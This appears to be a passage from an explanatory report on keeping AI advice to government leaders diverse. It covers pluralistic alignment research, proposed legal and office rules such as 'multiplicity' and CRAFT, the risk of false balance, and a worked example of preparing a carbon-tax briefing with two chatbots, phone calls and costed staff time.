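In *Multiplicity as an AI Governance Principle*, the legal scholar Shur-Ofry (2023) compares state-funded models to public broadcasting. She cites research that links strong public broadcasters to more diverse content, and thinks it more realistic to expect variety from a state-funded model than from companies with other incentives. The comparison depends on the broadcaster being independent. A government that controls its model's training also controls the advice its successors will inherit, and could leave out its opponents' ideas.

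### Training one model to represent many views

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build disagreement into a single model. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, describes its main forms. An Overton pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question in one reply. It is named after the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public considers acceptable. A steerable model takes a particular perspective when the user asks for it. A distributional model varies its answers, giving each one as often as people in a given population would.

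The Overton form is the most useful to a leader because it can put several policies in one briefing. A distributional model could represent expert opinion perfectly and still never show her a policy that a minority of experts favor. If 5% of experts favor a policy, the model recommends it in one answer out of twenty on average, so a leader who asks ten times has only about a 40% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.95^10).

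Current models fall well short of Overton pluralism. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2026), Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues had about 1,200 Americans judge how well eight models' answers to 60 questions represented their own views. They grouped people with similar views and calculated what share of the groups each answer represented adequately. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 would mean adequately representing every group. Companies hadn't trained these models to do well on the measure, so the scores don't show what training could achieve.

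Steering gives mixed results. Opinion surveys suggested that a short description of a person could move a model's answers towards those of the person's group. But in the regulatory comments, personas changed which side a model took more than they changed its arguments. Spangher and colleagues note that most work on pluralistic alignment uses invented disagreements or opinions that people state in isolation. These are easier to imitate than a union's objection to a particular clause. *Modular Pluralism* (2024), by Shangbin Feng and colleagues, connects a large model to several small ones, each trained on one community's text. Parties and unions could then supply their own small models for a shared adviser, although a small model can't contribute arguments its community never wrote down.

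The public can also help write a model's rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a model. The process still produced one set of rules and one model. That model showed less bias against social groups than one trained on Anthropic's own rules, but the political views in its answers were similar.

The Overton form also requires someone to decide which views are reasonable. Developers have to exclude crank theories without also depriving the minister of unfashionable ideas, such as monetarism in Britain in 1970.

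### Rules for the office

Offices can set rules without waiting for better models. The CRAFT principles, which Fourie and colleagues published in July 2026, are control, rigor, accountability, fairness and transparency. Control means that an office decides what it will use a model for and keeps the ability to do the work without one. Rigor means checking output against original sources. Accountability means that a named person answers for each decision the model contributed to. Fairness means identifying people and ideas that the model has underrepresented and looking for them elsewhere, so it comes closest to protecting the range of options.

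Officials following the "transparency" principle disclose more as the model's role moves from wording to substance. They would need to disclose little or nothing if a model corrected the grammar of a carbon tax paper, but would need to disclose its role fully if it suggested the tax rate. Fourie and colleagues follow the rule themselves, stating that a model helped collect their sources, criticized parts of the document and drafted its summary table. The principles are sensible, but nobody has yet tested them on officials.

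Government guidance is often vaguer. Britain's AI Playbook requires "meaningful human control at the right stages" and official review of AI output. Germany's federal guidelines call for human oversight and traceable results, but let each authority decide which steps can use AI while keeping the results traceable. AlgorithmWatch objects that such documents rarely define oversight or a "human in the loop". An official can technically meet the requirement by skimming a draft and approving it. Reviewers may also be unable to tell which parts came from the AI, and no individual reviewer can see that ten departments have received the same slanted answer.

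The Swiss government's AI competence network goes a little further, saying officials must always be able to justify decisions based on AI results. AlgorithmWatch is working on stricter principles, under which officials would treat every output as a draft full of choices they didn't make, and show how they challenged or accepted those choices. An office could apply this to a list of options by requiring the responsible official to write her own list first, then record what she added to the AI's list, what she removed and why. The evidence that people have more original ideas when they think before consulting a model is limited, but writing the list first takes very little effort.

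The German guidelines and a guide for civil servants from Cambridge University's Bennett School both support trying several prompts for the same question. But some official training advises users to add context, such as which minister the briefing is for, and AlgorithmWatch's tests suggest that this can change how the model assesses the evidence. An aide can check by asking once with the minister's name and once without. If the recommended policy changes, she knows that the name affected the answer.

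Asking for several answers at once may also help. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) found that asking models to list several answers, with a probability for each, made their creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as ordinary prompting did. As with Schaeffer and colleagues' reworded requests, a higher score needn't mean many new ideas, but the method is worth trying because it adds only one sentence to the prompt.

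Keeping prompts on file lets colleagues see how the wording shaped the answer, and lets an auditor compare departments. Opening the file to freedom-of-information requests would also let outsiders do what South Korea's opposition did with President Lee's question to Gemini. But officials may then stop asking awkward questions, or ask them on their own phones. Robert Hazell and colleagues at University College London found little evidence in 2010 that Britain's information law had made officials' written advice less frank, though typing half-formed thoughts into a chatbot is more private than writing a memo. Releasing prompts only after the decision would reduce the problem, but the rules would also need to cover personal phones.

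### A legal principle of multiplicity

Shur-Ofry proposes that AI law adopt "multiplicity" as a principle, which means exposing users to multiple options and narratives, or at least alerting them that these exist, and encouraging them to look further. She argues that the usual principles of AI regulation don't do this. A right to an explanation does little for someone who gets a sensible answer and sees no reason to question it. Rules against bias mostly protect individuals from discrimination, but a narrower range of ideas harms society gradually, without a particular victim.

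Companies could build multiplicity into their products, so that users see more than one possible answer. When Shur-Ofry asked ChatGPT for the three most important people of the nineteenth century, one reply named Napoleon, Queen Victoria and Abraham Lincoln. Another said the answer depended on one's criteria and that others might disagree. She prefers the tentative reply and also approves of the button that lets users generate a new answer. More ambitious steps include training models on text from more cultures and languages.

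She also wants enough competing AI systems for people to get a second opinion, though she admits that few companies can afford to build them. She suggests fiduciary duties, like those a lawyer owes a client, as one legal basis. *Multiplicity as an AI Governance Principle* (2025), the version in the Indiana Law Journal, also stresses teaching people how AI works. According to Hebrew University's *How AI Might Be Narrowing Our Worldview*, she is now working with computer scientists on simple ways to make models' output more diverse.

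Companies could comply with the proposal without giving leaders any more options. For example, a chatbot could recommend a carbon tax and alert the minister that other approaches exist, without making a serious case for any of them. A stricter law could require a minimum score on a test like Poole-Dayan and colleagues', but the regulator would then have to decide which views count. Governments can avoid some of this difficulty by starting with the AI systems they buy. A contract could require the supplier to report how many distinct policies its model offers on a set of past decisions, using lists of options that people from several parties have written.

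### What more variety costs

Every remedy takes time, and AI appeals to officials largely because it saves time. AlgorithmWatch accepts that safeguards create friction but considers it an integral part of democracy. That is a good reason to apply safeguards to a proposed new tax, but it is a weak one for minor work such as the third revision of a parking rule. An office that applies every safeguard to every paper will probably stop taking them seriously.

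More variety can also mislead. Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff studied coverage of global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002 for *Balance as Bias* (2004). Just over half of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural changes could explain it, although scientists overwhelmingly held the first view. A chatbot told to argue both sides can repeat this mistake. A minister should hear several sides of the debate over whether to tax carbon, because that disagreement is real and involves values, but she doesn't need a balanced page on whether carbon dioxide warms the planet.

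Adding weak options to a list can narrow a leader's real choice. Henry Kissinger joked in his memoirs that officials would offer a president nuclear war, surrender and the present policy. A chatbot will supply ten options if asked, and an aide who wants the minister to choose one of them can surround it with bad ones. Advisers can make a serious case for an option without giving every option the same space or pretending that the evidence for each is equally strong.

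### A briefing on a carbon tax

Suppose a finance minister leans towards a tax of $50 on each ton of carbon dioxide and wants a briefing by tomorrow. Her country emits 100 million taxable tons a year and has 20 million households, so the tax would raise about $5 billion a year at first, or $250 per household. She has an aide who covers the subject, a colleague who can spare about an hour, and chatbots from two companies.

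The aide and her colleague first write separate lists without AI. Together, the lists contain three options: the tax with equal payments to all households, the tax with a cut in income tax, and a limit on total emissions with permits that companies can trade.

The aide then asks both chatbots how the country could cut emissions, rather than how to design the tax. She leaves out the minister's name, party and preference, and asks for options that differ as much as possible. The chatbots add a new option, strict standards for cars and buildings instead of a tax. One also proposes using a carbon tax to fund both the $250 payments and a $5 billion cut in income tax. The colleague drops this proposal because it spends the same $5 billion twice.

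Next, the aide calls a steelworkers' union and a think tank that opposes carbon taxes, since both can argue sincerely for positions that a chatbot would only act out. The union wants the state to invest in cleaner steel plants before any tax begins. The think tank wants no new climate tax and more spending on flood defenses.

Finally, the aide asks one of the chatbots who would lose under the minister's favorite, the tax with equal payments. It suggests rural families who drive a lot. The colleague checks the arithmetic and finds that a family whose fuel produces eight tons a year would pay $400, get $250 back and lose $150. She is persuaded, so she raises the objection at the meeting in her own name.

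| Step | Staff time (rough guess) | Options added and kept |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate lists without AI | 40 minutes | 3 |
| Varied lists from two chatbots | 30 minutes | 1 |
| Calls to the union and the think tank | 60 minutes | 2 |
| Criticism of the favorite option | 20 minutes | 0 |
| Removing weak options and filing the prompts | 30 minutes | 0 |
| Total | 3 hours | 6 |

The minister gets six substantially different options. If the aide had only asked one chatbot how to design a $50 carbon tax, the minister might have received six versions of the same tax. The phone calls take the most time and are the easiest step to skip, but they add two policies that the staff and both chatbots missed. The results depend on whom the aide calls, so a colleague with different politics should suggest one of the names.

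The briefing shows which options have strong evidence and which rest mostly on a view of what government should do. It includes one line on the rejected proposal and the reason it was rejected, in case the minister disagrees, and names the aide as the person responsible. If the minister asks her own chatbot that evening and returns with a seventh option, the aide can check its arithmetic and add the prompt to the file.
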